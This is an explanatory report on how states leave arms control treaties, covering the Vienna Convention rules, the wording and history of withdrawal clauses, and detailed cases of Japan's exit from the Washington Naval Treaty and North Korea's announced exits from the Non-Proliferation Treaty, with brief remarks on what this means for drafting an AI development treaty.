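# Withdrawal clauses and exit from arms control and technology treaties

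## How a state leaves a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. In arms control treaties, states limit or give up weapons, for example by capping the number of missiles each side may deploy or by banning a weapon outright. Most of the well-known ones contain a withdrawal clause, usually near the end, that lets a state leave after a few months' notice. States have been leaving such treaties for most of a century. Japan gave up the naval limits of the 1920s, North Korea announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States left two missile treaties with Moscow. In 2025 several European states began leaving the convention against landmines. Anyone who drafts an international agreement to pause or cap the development of artificial intelligence (AI) must now also decide how a state could leave it.

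How a state may leave a treaty depends first on the treaty's own terms. If the treaty doesn't address withdrawal, lawyers turn to the default rules in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so whether a given rule applies to it depends largely on whether that rule has also become customary international law, which binds states because they follow it in practice and regard it as law.

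### The ways out

A state ordinarily leaves a treaty by withdrawing, which lawyers also call denunciation. It notifies the other parties that it is leaving and, once the notice period has passed, no longer has to perform the treaty. Article 54 of the Convention allows withdrawal "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty". As Helfer (2012) points out in *Terminating Treaties*, a state that ignores the treaty's exit terms is still a party, and possibly one in breach. When a treaty has only two parties, either one's withdrawal ends it for both. A treaty with many parties normally continues among those that stay, even if fewer remain than were needed for it to enter into force.

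Under Article 54, the parties can also end a treaty, or allow one of them to leave, at any time if they all consent. Some treaties expire. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a term of ten years, which the two governments could extend by no more than five. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons, began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties made it indefinite. Unlike withdrawal, expiry does not require any government to announce anything or give a reason.

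A state that suspends a treaty temporarily stops carrying it out but remains a party. It may do so if the treaty allows it, if all the parties agree, or in response to another party's violation. During the suspension, Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to "refrain from acts tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. Russia unilaterally suspended New START in 2023, and *Treaties in Limbo*, in the Fordham International Law Journal, examines that suspension as a problem of treaty law.

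Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Building a missile that the treaty bans would qualify, while filing a report late would be unlikely to. If the treaty has two parties, the injured party may terminate it or suspend all or part of it. *Reheating the Cold War* (2019), a legal analysis of the American exit from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, reports that lawyers widely regard this rule as customary law, which would bind even states outside the Convention.

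The rule is stricter for treaties with many parties. The other parties can end the treaty, or suspend it as a group, only if they all agree. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty towards the violator alone. Any innocent party may also suspend the treaty for itself if one state's breach "radically changes the position of every party". This exception applies most obviously to disarmament. When one member of a weapons ban secretly rearms, every other member is exposed, and it would make little sense to let each of them respond only in its dealings with the violator.

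Changed circumstances under Article 62 are a much harder ground to use. The change must be fundamental and unforeseen by the parties, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused, or use the rule to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary. Helfer (2005) observes in *Exiting Treaties* that such excuses are interpreted narrowly in international law, so most one-sided departures count as breaches.

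Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government that relies on breach or changed circumstances to leave a treaty must notify the other parties in writing, with its reasons. Unless the matter is specially urgent, it must then wait at least three months before it stops complying. If any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Article 68 lets the state revoke its notice before the exit takes effect.

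Once a treaty has ended, Article 70 releases the parties from performing it further, but rights and obligations that arose while it was in force remain. A withdrawing state is still responsible for its earlier violations, including any it committed during the notice period. Under Article 43, leaving a treaty does not affect duties a state owes under other rules of international law.

### When the treaty has no exit clause

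A study cited by Helfer, of 142 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection, found that more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties may not withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless they can be shown to have intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Even then, the leaving state must give at least twelve months' notice.

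This wording conceals a disagreement. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who reported to the United Nations' International Law Commission on the question in 1957, thought the parties to a treaty without an exit clause should have to agree before anyone left, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. His successor, Sir Humphrey Waldock, rejected a general presumption against exit and tried in 1963 to sort treaties by type. He put disarmament treaties among those that should "continue in force indefinitely", so on his view a weapons ban without an exit clause would have been harder to leave than a trade agreement without one. His proposal divided the Commission, which settled on the vaguer test of intention and nature.

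North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The United Nations Human Rights Committee answered that the omission was deliberate, since other human rights instruments of the period did provide for withdrawal, and that the treaty was not a temporary one whose nature implies a right to leave. The Secretary-General also concluded that North Korea could not leave on its own, but his reason was that it needed the consent of every other party. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report to the Committee, which suggests that it had accepted that it was still bound.

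Whether Article 56 is customary law remains unsettled. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union held that sovereignty gave every state the right to withdraw from any treaty, even one without an exit clause. Soviet delegates worried that including such a clause might suggest that the right did not exist without it.

### The supreme-interests clause

The standard arms control exit clause goes back to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, includes the withdrawal article in its entry for 25 July, eleven days before the treaty was signed in Moscow. The final wording is in Article IV of the UK government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964). Negotiators have copied it, with additions, ever since. The clause consists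 of a few phrases, each with its own function.

The phrase "in exercising its national sovereignty" presents withdrawal as something a state may do because it is a state. Its inclusion in the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a concession to Moscow. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, read the finished article as a compromise in which the Americans got a clause with conditions and the Soviets got an acknowledgement of the underlying right.

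"If it decides" settles who judges. The leaving state does, and no court or vote of the parties comes into it.

The drafters deliberately left "extraordinary events" undefined. In 1963 they had three situations in mind: a party breaking the treaty, a state outside the treaty carrying out nuclear explosions that threatened a party's security, and explosions that nobody could trace to a particular state. The Soviet Union did not want to name potential nuclear powers such as China in the text, and the phrase "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" covered them without naming them. The phrase also limits the grounds for withdrawal. A quarrel over fishing rights, for example, would not be a ground for resuming nuclear tests.

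The threshold for withdrawal is that events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country." The verb is in the perfect tense, so the harm to the state's security must already have happened. Brazil noticed this in 1967 and proposed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also cover circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a state's supreme interest. Nigeria proposed several grounds, including a failure by other states to join that upset the regional balance of power, and later suggested "important international developments" as a ground. Egypt wanted narrower grounds, limited to actual violations of the treaty or a third state supplying nuclear weapons to another. None of these amendments was adopted.

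The vague wording was useful. Nielsen and Simpson write that Italy and West Germany worried that NATO might dissolve, and cite a 1991 study by Bunn, Van Doren and Fischer for the two countries' reluctance to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely. An open-ended clause let each country suppose that it could leave the treaty if the alliance ended. According to Mohammed Shaker's history of the negotiations, the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, mentioned the end of NATO as a possible ground for withdrawal. A precise list of grounds would have forced the negotiators to argue about that possibility in public.

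The Non-Proliferation Treaty added procedural requirements to the 1963 test ban's withdrawal clause. A state leaving the test ban need only give the other parties three months' notice. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawing state must also notify the United Nations Security Council and attach a statement explaining which extraordinary events, in its view, have put those interests in danger. Brazil opposed notifying the Council because its members might include states outside the treaty. Romania tried to remove the required statement, arguing that the withdrawing government alone should determine its content. Shaker fairly described the additions as an "additional brake on hasty withdrawal action". The Council has time to examine a withdrawal and can condemn it, but the treaty gives it no veto.

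In 1995, as he prepared to accept a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, President Clinton announced a condition under which he might invoke the withdrawal clause. *Article IX*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary on that treaty's withdrawal terms, reports that he would be prepared to do so if his advisers could no longer certify the safety or reliability of a critical type of American warhead. An ageing warhead is related to the subject of a test ban, but it involves no act by another state. The wording the negotiators chose in the 1960s covers much more than violations by other parties and acts by outsiders, which, as Nielsen and Simpson note, were almost all they had considered.

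### Does good faith limit the decision?

The law journal note *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* argues that a state cannot leave for just any reason, even if it is the judge of its own reasons. The note relies on the jurist Egon Schwelb, who accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself but insisted that it must do so in good faith. He argued that the parties cannot have meant to adopt "the anarchic idea of the unfettered right of a sovereign state" to free itself from a treaty. The text of the clause offers some support for this view. Anthony Aust, a British authority on treaty law, thought that the duty to supply a statement of events implies a duty to have grounds. The drafters also seem unlikely to have written "extraordinary" and "related to the subject matter" if they had intended those words to exclude nothing.

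The opposing argument relies on the same text. A state may withdraw if it "decides" that its interests are in jeopardy, and its statement need only list the events it "regards" as having jeopardized them. Both verbs refer to the government's own judgment. Proposals to tie withdrawal to proven violations failed, which suggests that the negotiators knew they were leaving the decision to each government. States have also never accepted an outside verdict on their supreme interests.

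Schwelb's reading of the law seems better. The words "if it decides" leave the decision to the withdrawing state, but that doesn't mean the decision can be a sham. A government that cited a threat it knew to be fictitious would be abusing the clause. The limit covers only that kind of case, since a government that sincerely exaggerates a danger is still acting in good faith. Outsiders can rarely prove that an exaggeration was insincere. If they did, the withdrawal could be challenged as ineffective, and the state would arguably still be a party to the treaty and in breach of it. That would matter to lawyers and to states seeking a legal basis for sanctions, but it would not by itself restore inspections.

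### Exit terms in ten treaties

The table sets out the exit article of each treaty. A depositary is the state or official that keeps the original text and receives notices on the parties' behalf. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* contains the wording of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and the U.S. Department of State publishes the exit article of the Chemical Weapons Convention. For the INF Treaty, the NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* give the same notice period.

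| Treaty and year of signature | Exit article | Duration | Notice period | Who receives notice | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | XXIII | To the end of 1936, then until two years after any party's notice | Two years | United States government, which informs the rest | None |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | IV | Unlimited | Three months | All parties | No statement |
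| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | X | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months | All parties, Security Council | Statement of extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | XIII | Unlimited | Three months | All parties, Security Council | Statement of extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | XV | Unlimited | Six months | The other party | Statement of extraordinary events |
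| INF Treaty, 1987 | XV | Unlimited | Six months | The other party | Statement of extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | XVI | Unlimited | 90 days | All parties, Executive Council, depositary, Security Council | Statement of extraordinary events |
| Ottawa Convention on landmines, 1997 | 20 | Unlimited | Six months, or until the end of any armed conflict the state is then fighting | All parties, depositary, Security Council | Full explanation of reasons |
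| New START, 2010 | XIV | Ten years, extendable by up to five | Three months | The other party | Statement of extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 17 | Unlimited | Twelve months, or until the state is no longer party to an armed conflict | Depositary | Statement of extraordinary events |

Commentators sometimes misquote these notice periods. Nielsen and Simpson list 90 days' notice among the conditions for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the article they quote on their opening page requires three months. The Chemical Weapons Convention's period is the one set in days. Three calendar months can run from 89 to 92 days, so the error is small, but it could change the date on which a state's obligations end.

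One power's notice ended the Washington treaty for everyone, whereas a state that leaves any of the later multilateral agreements leaves alone. The landmine convention has no supreme-interests test and requires only an explanation, but it makes up for this with a rule on armed conflict. Under that rule, which the 2017 nuclear ban shares, a state at war when its notice runs out stays bound until the fighting is over. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 on the treatment of war victims have a similar rule. These rules exist because a state is most likely to want to escape a humanitarian rule when it is fighting.

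### Obligations that outlast exit

Article 70 releases a departing state from its obligations "unless the treaty otherwise provides". Some treaties have a survival clause, which keeps certain obligations in force for a period after a party leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in the energy sector, continues to apply for twenty years to investments made before the withdrawal (Huikuri and Shim 2024, *Never Let Me Go*). The owner of an existing power station could therefore still bring claims against the state long after the government that withdrew has left office. Many bilateral investment treaties have similar clauses lasting ten, fifteen or twenty years.

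An investor who builds a power station cannot move it if the host government changes its mind, and would not build it if treaty protection could lapse in a few months.

None of the ten arms control treaties in the table limits a state's weapons after its withdrawal takes effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest. It requires a state that leaves to keep fulfilling its duties under other relevant rules of international law, "particularly the Geneva Protocol of 1925", which bans using chemical weapons in war but not making them. So a state could leave the Convention and lawfully build up a stockpile, though it would still have no right to use it.

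### Why drafters do not simply close the door

Drafters rarely leave out an exit clause, even in treaties against dangerous weapons, and Helfer's account of treaty design explains why. Governments sign without knowing how their partners will behave or what the world will look like in twenty years, and an exit clause insures them against a treaty that turns out badly. More states will join if they can leave, and they may also accept deeper commitments. The clause also gives a state that finds the treaty intolerable a lawful and public way to quit, when it might otherwise stay in and cheat.

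The same clause undermines cooperation after states have joined. A government may use it, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome. Other members know this, so those that would prefer to cooperate have less reason to invest in the treaty. For a weapons treaty, that investment can mean dismantling missiles or closing factories, which is a great deal to ask when other members can leave on three months' notice. Helfer concludes that drafters should set exit conditions that deter opportunistic withdrawal without discouraging cautious states from joining.

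Some evidence suggests that governments think about exit in this way. Huikuri and Shim coded the exit terms of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties and calculated how long each would bind a state that tried to leave immediately after ratifying it. When the capital-exporting country was a democracy, the period was longer for treaties with less democratic partners, as one would expect if exporters demand stricter terms from governments they trust less. The pattern did not appear when the exporter was an autocracy. The finding applies only loosely to arms control, because these treaties are about money and a superpower negotiating over missiles may be unable to bind its rival for twenty years.

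Delay also gives domestic politics time to change. On 1 June 2017, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. Parties could not withdraw during the agreement's first three years and then had to give twelve months' notice. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost, and the country rejoined under his successor 107 days later. With three months' notice and no initial waiting period, the United States would have been outside the agreement for more than three years.

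In arms control, the length of the notice period matters mainly in combination with breakout time, the time a state needs to go from compliance to the capability the treaty forbids. If a state honours its obligations until its withdrawal takes effect, the other parties' warning is the sum of the two. With three months' notice and a breakout time of two years, they have 27 months to negotiate or rearm. If breakout takes two weeks, they have three and a half months, and less if the state starts work in secret during the notice period.

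## Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning bigger battleships, and none of them wanted to bear the cost for long. They met with France and Italy in Washington that November, and on 6 February 1922 the five powers signed a treaty limiting the number, size and guns of their largest warships. It took effect in August 1923. Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for all five at the close of 1936. Ten months later Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

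### What the treaty capped

The treaty was mainly about capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches in calibre. The text, published in Britain as the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), set these ceilings on each fleet:

| Power | Capital ships (total tons) | Aircraft carriers (total tons) |
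|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty limited capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. With a few exceptions, the signatories could not begin new ones until November 1931. They also had to scrap ships. The American list included thirteen unfinished ships, and the Japanese list included six unfinished ships and eight that were only planned. Each navy could convert two of the ships it was due to scrap into aircraft carriers.

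The Washington Naval Treaty capped a technology by limiting two things an outsider could measure, the weight of a ship and the bore of its guns, as proxies for fighting power. To prevent evasion, it barred the powers from building oversized ships for foreign navies, preparing merchant ships to carry heavy guns, or adding more than 3,000 tons of protection when rebuilding old battleships. The negotiators also had to agree on how to weigh a ship, and the "standard displacement" they chose excluded fuel. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists the treaty among the precedents for limiting AI.

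The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have, so the competition moved to cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 capped cruiser fleets too, and extended the pause in battleship building by five years, to the end of 1936.

### Article XXIII

The Washington treaty was to remain in force until at least 31 December 1936 (see the table of exit terms). Any power could end it on or after that date by giving at least two years' notice, without stating reasons. The notice period began on the day the American government received the notice.

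Any notice given before the end of 1934 would have ended the treaty on the same date, so a government that wanted to leave as early as possible had no reason to hurry. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. A month's delay would have kept all five navies under the limits for another month.

Letting one country's notice end the treaty for everyone is hard on the powers that want to stay, but it suits a treaty built on ratios. Britain accepted 525,000 tons because Japan accepted 315,000, and it would hardly have kept to that limit while Japan built freely. Japan's notice also ended the limits between Britain and the United States, though the two had no quarrel over them.

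Article XXIII also required all the powers to meet in conference within a year of a notice of termination. Short of withdrawing, a power could ask for a conference to revise the treaty or, in a war that affected its naval defence, suspend most of its obligations until the fighting stopped.

The 1930 London Naval Treaty needed no notice to end. Article 23, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, set nearly all of its provisions to expire on the same day the Washington treaty would end by notice. The article also called for a conference in 1935.

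### Why Japan gave notice

Japan objected to the ratio that set its ceiling at 60% of the American and British ones, and by 1934 its government would no longer sign anything that preserved it. In September the American naval attaché in Tokyo warned Washington that Japan would demand equality and denounce the treaty by the end of the year, according to the World War II Multimedia Database. Talks between the American and Japanese delegations opened in London on 24 October. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single ceiling on total tonnage for all navies. A month later its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, told an audience in Philadelphia that Japan was going to give notice of withdrawal, according to *No Ratios*, a newspaper report in Papers Past.

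Japan first asked the other powers to give notice jointly with it, and none agreed. In the message accompanying Japan's own notice, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and abolish or sharply reduce "aggressive war vessels". He added that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement". Article XXIII did not require Japan to seek joint notice, explain its aims or give this assurance.

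The American response was mild. Norman Davis, who led the delegation in London, advised in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* against punishing Japan for "doing something she has a legal right to do". He thought Japan's illegal act was its breach of the Nine Power Treaty on China, which was a separate matter. He also thought an immediate public statement would look provocative and suggested waiting a few days, but Secretary of State Cordell Hull issued one the same day. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) acknowledged the right to leave, expressed regret, and pointed out that the limits still had two years to run. He rejected the common upper limit, arguing that nations with different defensive needs should have equal security, which does not require equal fleets.

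### What two years of talking produced

The conference that Article XXIII required opened in London on 9 December 1935, twenty days before the deadline. Japan walked out on 15 January 1936, the day the other delegations rejected the common upper limit. The conference continued without Japan until 26 March, according to the U.S. State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*.

Keeping the ratios without Japan also proved impossible. In Senate testimony reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, Davis later said that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to renew them. The treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed on 25 March 1936 therefore had no ceilings on total tonnage. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on a battleship and lowered the gun limit from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 if Japan did not agree to the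 change. The parties also had to give one another the details of each new ship before laying its keel. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942.

Britain kept trying to get Japan to accept the 14-inch gun limit. Japan first answered that it would not accept limits on the quality of ships without limits on their quantity, a reply that Hull (1937) passed on in January 1937 in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that Japan had given its final refusal on 27 March 1937 (Hansard, 1937).

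The 1936 treaty had an escalator clause, which the 1922 treaty lacked. If a country outside the treaty built beyond its limits, a party could exceed them too after consulting the other parties, and the treaty would remain in force.

### The Yamato timetable

Japan started designing its next battleship long before it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The enthusiast's history *Yamato class genesis* (2018), which draws on the papers of the naval architect Yuzuru Hiraga, traces the design back to September 1929, when Hiraga sketched a ship of 62,000 tons with nine 45-centimetre guns. Work on guns of 46 and 51 centimetres (about 18 and 20 inches) began in April 1934. In July another designer, Iwakichi Ezaki, drew two battleships with 46-centimetre guns, of 50,000 and 67,000 tons. In October, the month the London talks opened, the Naval General Staff ordered an official design with at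 least eight such guns and armour to withstand shells of the same size.

None of this broke the treaty, which prohibited the powers from building or acquiring an oversized ship and from mounting an oversized gun on a ship, but not from designing them. The navy could also test components on permitted vessels. It tested large diesel engines and electric welding on a submarine tender, and parts of the new superstructure on an old battlecruiser that it had disarmed. *Yamato class genesis* also describes cruisers that Japan built or designed with 6-inch guns but intended to refit with 8-inch guns later.

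The design still took a long time. Navypedia, a reference site on warships, counts 24 versions from 1934 and 1935. By October 1935 the navy had settled the main characteristics, which were nine 46-centimetre guns, a speed of 27 knots, and combined diesel and steam engines. It then abandoned the diesels because replacing such large engines inside a finished hull would have been very difficult. The final design was not ready until March 1937. Workers at the Kure yard laid the Yamato's keel on 4 November 1937, 308 days after the treaty lapsed. *Yamato class battleships* lists the ship's completion date as 16 December 1941 and that of its sister, the Musashi, as August 1942.

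Other navies were also ready to build. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and designed both to the 35,000-ton limit with 14-inch guns. The United States began the North Carolina that October at the same nominal size, and gave it 16-inch guns after Japan refused to accept a 14-inch limit. France had started the 35,000-ton Richelieu in 1935. Italy had laid down two battleships in October 1934, while the limits were still in force, and declared them at 35,000 tons, but they came out several thousand tons heavier. Yamato was therefore the first ship since 1922 with guns over 16 inches, but not the first over the size limit.

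Even if the treaty had allowed Japan to leave immediately in December 1934, Japan probably could not have started building Yamato two years sooner. It had only just ordered the official design, and the trouble with the diesels would have come up anyway. The design was finished about three months after the limits lapsed, so most of the design work took place during the notice period. Construction was the more important delay. Yamato took just over four years to build, and Japan could not have begun secretly before 1937 without a serious risk of discovery. Rival navies had almost seven years between the notice and the ship's completion.

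### What the warning was worth

American intelligence knew that Japan was planning new battleships, but not exactly what they would be. The best-kept secret was the gun, which Japan officially called a 40-centimetre weapon. The ordnance site NavWeaps has compiled the American intelligence assessments. In 1936 the naval attaché in Tokyo reported designs of 45,000 to 55,000 tons and quoted secret testimony by the navy minister, who looked forward to "gaining an advantage which obviates the necessity for numerical equality". In January 1938 his successor reported two battleships under construction with 16-inch guns. As late as October 1942, with Yamato already in service, the Office of Naval Intelligence put the class at 35,000 tons.

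The minister's remark also casts doubt on the reason Japan gave for leaving. Japan publicly objected to inequality in total tonnage. Yet in December 1936, according to Japanese press reports relayed by the American ambassador, the navy minister told party representatives that the new programme did not aim at quantitative parity (Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). Japan could not outbuild the United States, but it could build larger ships. Its designers assumed that the need to fit through the locks of the Panama Canal would limit the size of American battleships. For a strategy of building larger ships, the caps on ship size and gun calibre mattered more than the tonnage ratio.

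Japan's withdrawal also ended its exchange of information about new ships. The 1922 treaty required each government to announce the keel date, displacement and dimensions of every replacement ship. In June 1937 the First Lord of the Admiralty told the Commons that Britain and Japan no longer exchanged such information and that he did not know Japan's plans (Hansard). Reports of 46,000-ton Japanese ships circulated early in 1938, and in February Japan refused to give Britain, France and the United States any assurances. Such declarations would have been useful but not fully reliable, since Italy had given a false figure under the same requirement.

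Japan's silence made the escalator clause awkward to use. The American government wanted no upper limit, but it admitted that it had no "completely convincing evidence" that the grounds for escalation in Article 25, one of the treaty's escalation provisions, had been met (U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938)). The British note cited reports of Japanese building and Japan's refusal to deny them. On 30 June 1938 the three parties signed a protocol that raised the limit for a battleship to 45,000 tons, ending the last of the Washington size limits eighteen months after the Washington treaty expired.

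### Success or postponement

The argument that the treaty succeeded rests on naval restraint. From 1922 until the end of 1936, the three largest fleets kept to their battleship limits, and dozens of ships were scrapped or never built. Before the Washington conference, Japan had shown interest in an 18-inch gun for a planned class of battleships, but no such gun went to sea on a new ship until Yamato, twenty years later. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, judges that the treaties generally served American security and finds that American naval strategists coped better with the treaty limits than with congressional neglect of the fleet. Some of the restraint would probably have happened without a treaty.

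However, one can argue that the treaty only delayed the arms race. Japan spent the last years of the limits designing a ship that would exceed them, and planned cruisers that it could refit with larger guns. Within a year of the limits lapsing, three navies laid down new battleships.

The second argument is right about the sequence of events but undervalues the delay. Japan could not lay down a battleship with 46-centimetre guns before 1937, and battleships were slow to build, so its first was completed nine days after it went to war with the United States in December 1941. The notice period contributed little to that result, because the treaty's fixed term had already ruled out an earlier start. The two years' notice did give negotiators time, which they used, but they could not overcome the underlying quarrel. By 1934 Japan had seized Manchuria and announced that it was leaving the League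 of Nations, and Andrade concludes that disarmament conferences succeed less often the deeper the antagonism between the nations taking part.

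## North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 to 2003

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and again in January 2003. No other state has announced withdrawal. Inspectors already suspected North Korea of breaking the treaty when it gave notice, whereas Japan had waited until the naval limits lapsed to build the giant battleship it designed while they applied. Governments have still not settled whether North Korea left the treaty.

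### The inspection dispute

Treaty members without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors account for each country's nuclear material and check that none has gone into weapons. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not conclude its safeguards agreement until 1992, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *DPRK Announces NPT Withdrawal*.

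Inspectors then visited Yongbyon, where North Korea had a small reactor and a plant that could separate plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. According to two of the treaty's negotiators, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, the inspectors concluded that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. North Korea refused them access to two nearby waste sites, where samples might have resolved the discrepancy.

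According to the IAEA, its director general demanded a special inspection in February 1993, a procedure in the safeguards agreement for access beyond declared sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. On 1 April the agency's Board of Governors found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council.

### A notice with one day left

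The three months' notice was due to expire on 12 June 1993. American and North Korean diplomats met in New York that month and issued a joint statement on 11 June. The United States gave assurances against the threat or use of force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

A state may revoke its notice before the exit takes effect, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not mention stopping the clock and restarting it years later. If North Korea had in effect revoked its notice, it was an ordinary member again and would have to give a full three months' notice the next time. North Korea's view was that it had used up all but one day of the period and could use the last day whenever it liked. (Bunn and Timerbaev count 89 days used, which assumes a 90-day period. By the calendar it was 91 of 92.)

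North Korea claimed that suspending its withdrawal from the treaty gave it a special status, and it allowed the IAEA only limited inspections. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that could have revealed the reactor's history. The Clinton administration considered using force. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang that June, and negotiations followed. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and the plutonium plant, with IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material.

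The arrangement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that North Korea disabled the agency's seals and cameras in December. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

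On 10 January 2003 the North Korean government declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal" from the treaty and said it was free of its safeguards agreement (Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*). The withdrawal was to take effect the next day (PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty*, 2003). North Korea said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons.

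### The stated reasons

North Korea's 1993 withdrawal notice cited Team Spirit, a military exercise that American and South Korean forces were holding in the South, and claimed that the IAEA's inspectors were not impartial. Bunn and Timerbaev reject both reasons as grounds for leaving under Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause.

They are convincing on the exercise. The two allies had held many like it, so it was hardly extraordinary, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They are less convincing when they call the inspectors' alleged bias unrelated to the treaty's subject. Inspection is one of the treaty's main requirements, so a member whose inspectors really were working for a hostile power would have a relevant complaint. North Korea's complaint fails because the inspectors were doing their job under the treaty when they found a discrepancy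 in its declaration and wanted to investigate it.

By 2003 North Korea had a somewhat better case for withdrawing. In a letter to the other parties, it complained that President George W. Bush had included it in his "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive strike. A nuclear power's threat to attack a member without nuclear weapons is much closer to the treaty's subject than a routine military exercise. But Bunn and Timerbaev point out that if North Korea was completing its 1993 notice, with one day left to wait, it had to rely on the reasons it gave then. To rely on the new reasons, it had to give a new notice and wait three months.

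The timing suggests that North Korea did not withdraw in good faith. It gave notice about two weeks after the agency's board backed the demand for a special inspection, and leaving the treaty was the only lawful way to escape that inspection. Ahlstrom, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, notes that North Korea invoked the clause after it had already violated the treaty. However, North Korea could have wanted to avoid the inspection and also sincerely feared an attack, and no court or other body with the power to rule on its good faith ever considered the question.

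### Why nobody settled the question

In 1993 the treaty's three depositary governments, the United States, Britain and Russia, publicly questioned whether North Korea's reasons for withdrawing qualified under the treaty. China did not want to force North Korea to stay in, so the Security Council's resolution of 11 May only called on the country to comply with its safeguards agreement and reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea ignored the call, and the Council took no further action before North Korea suspended its withdrawal.

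On the day of the second announcement, Japan's prime minister urged North Korea to reverse its decision (Koizumi 2003, *Comment by Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi Concerning North Korea's withdrawal*). The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Council again on 12 February. North Korea's state news agency replied that the board was ignoring the country's status as a state outside the treaty (KCNA 2003). China and Russia wanted negotiations, and China would probably have vetoed a binding order. The Council discussed the case on 9 April but only expressed concern.

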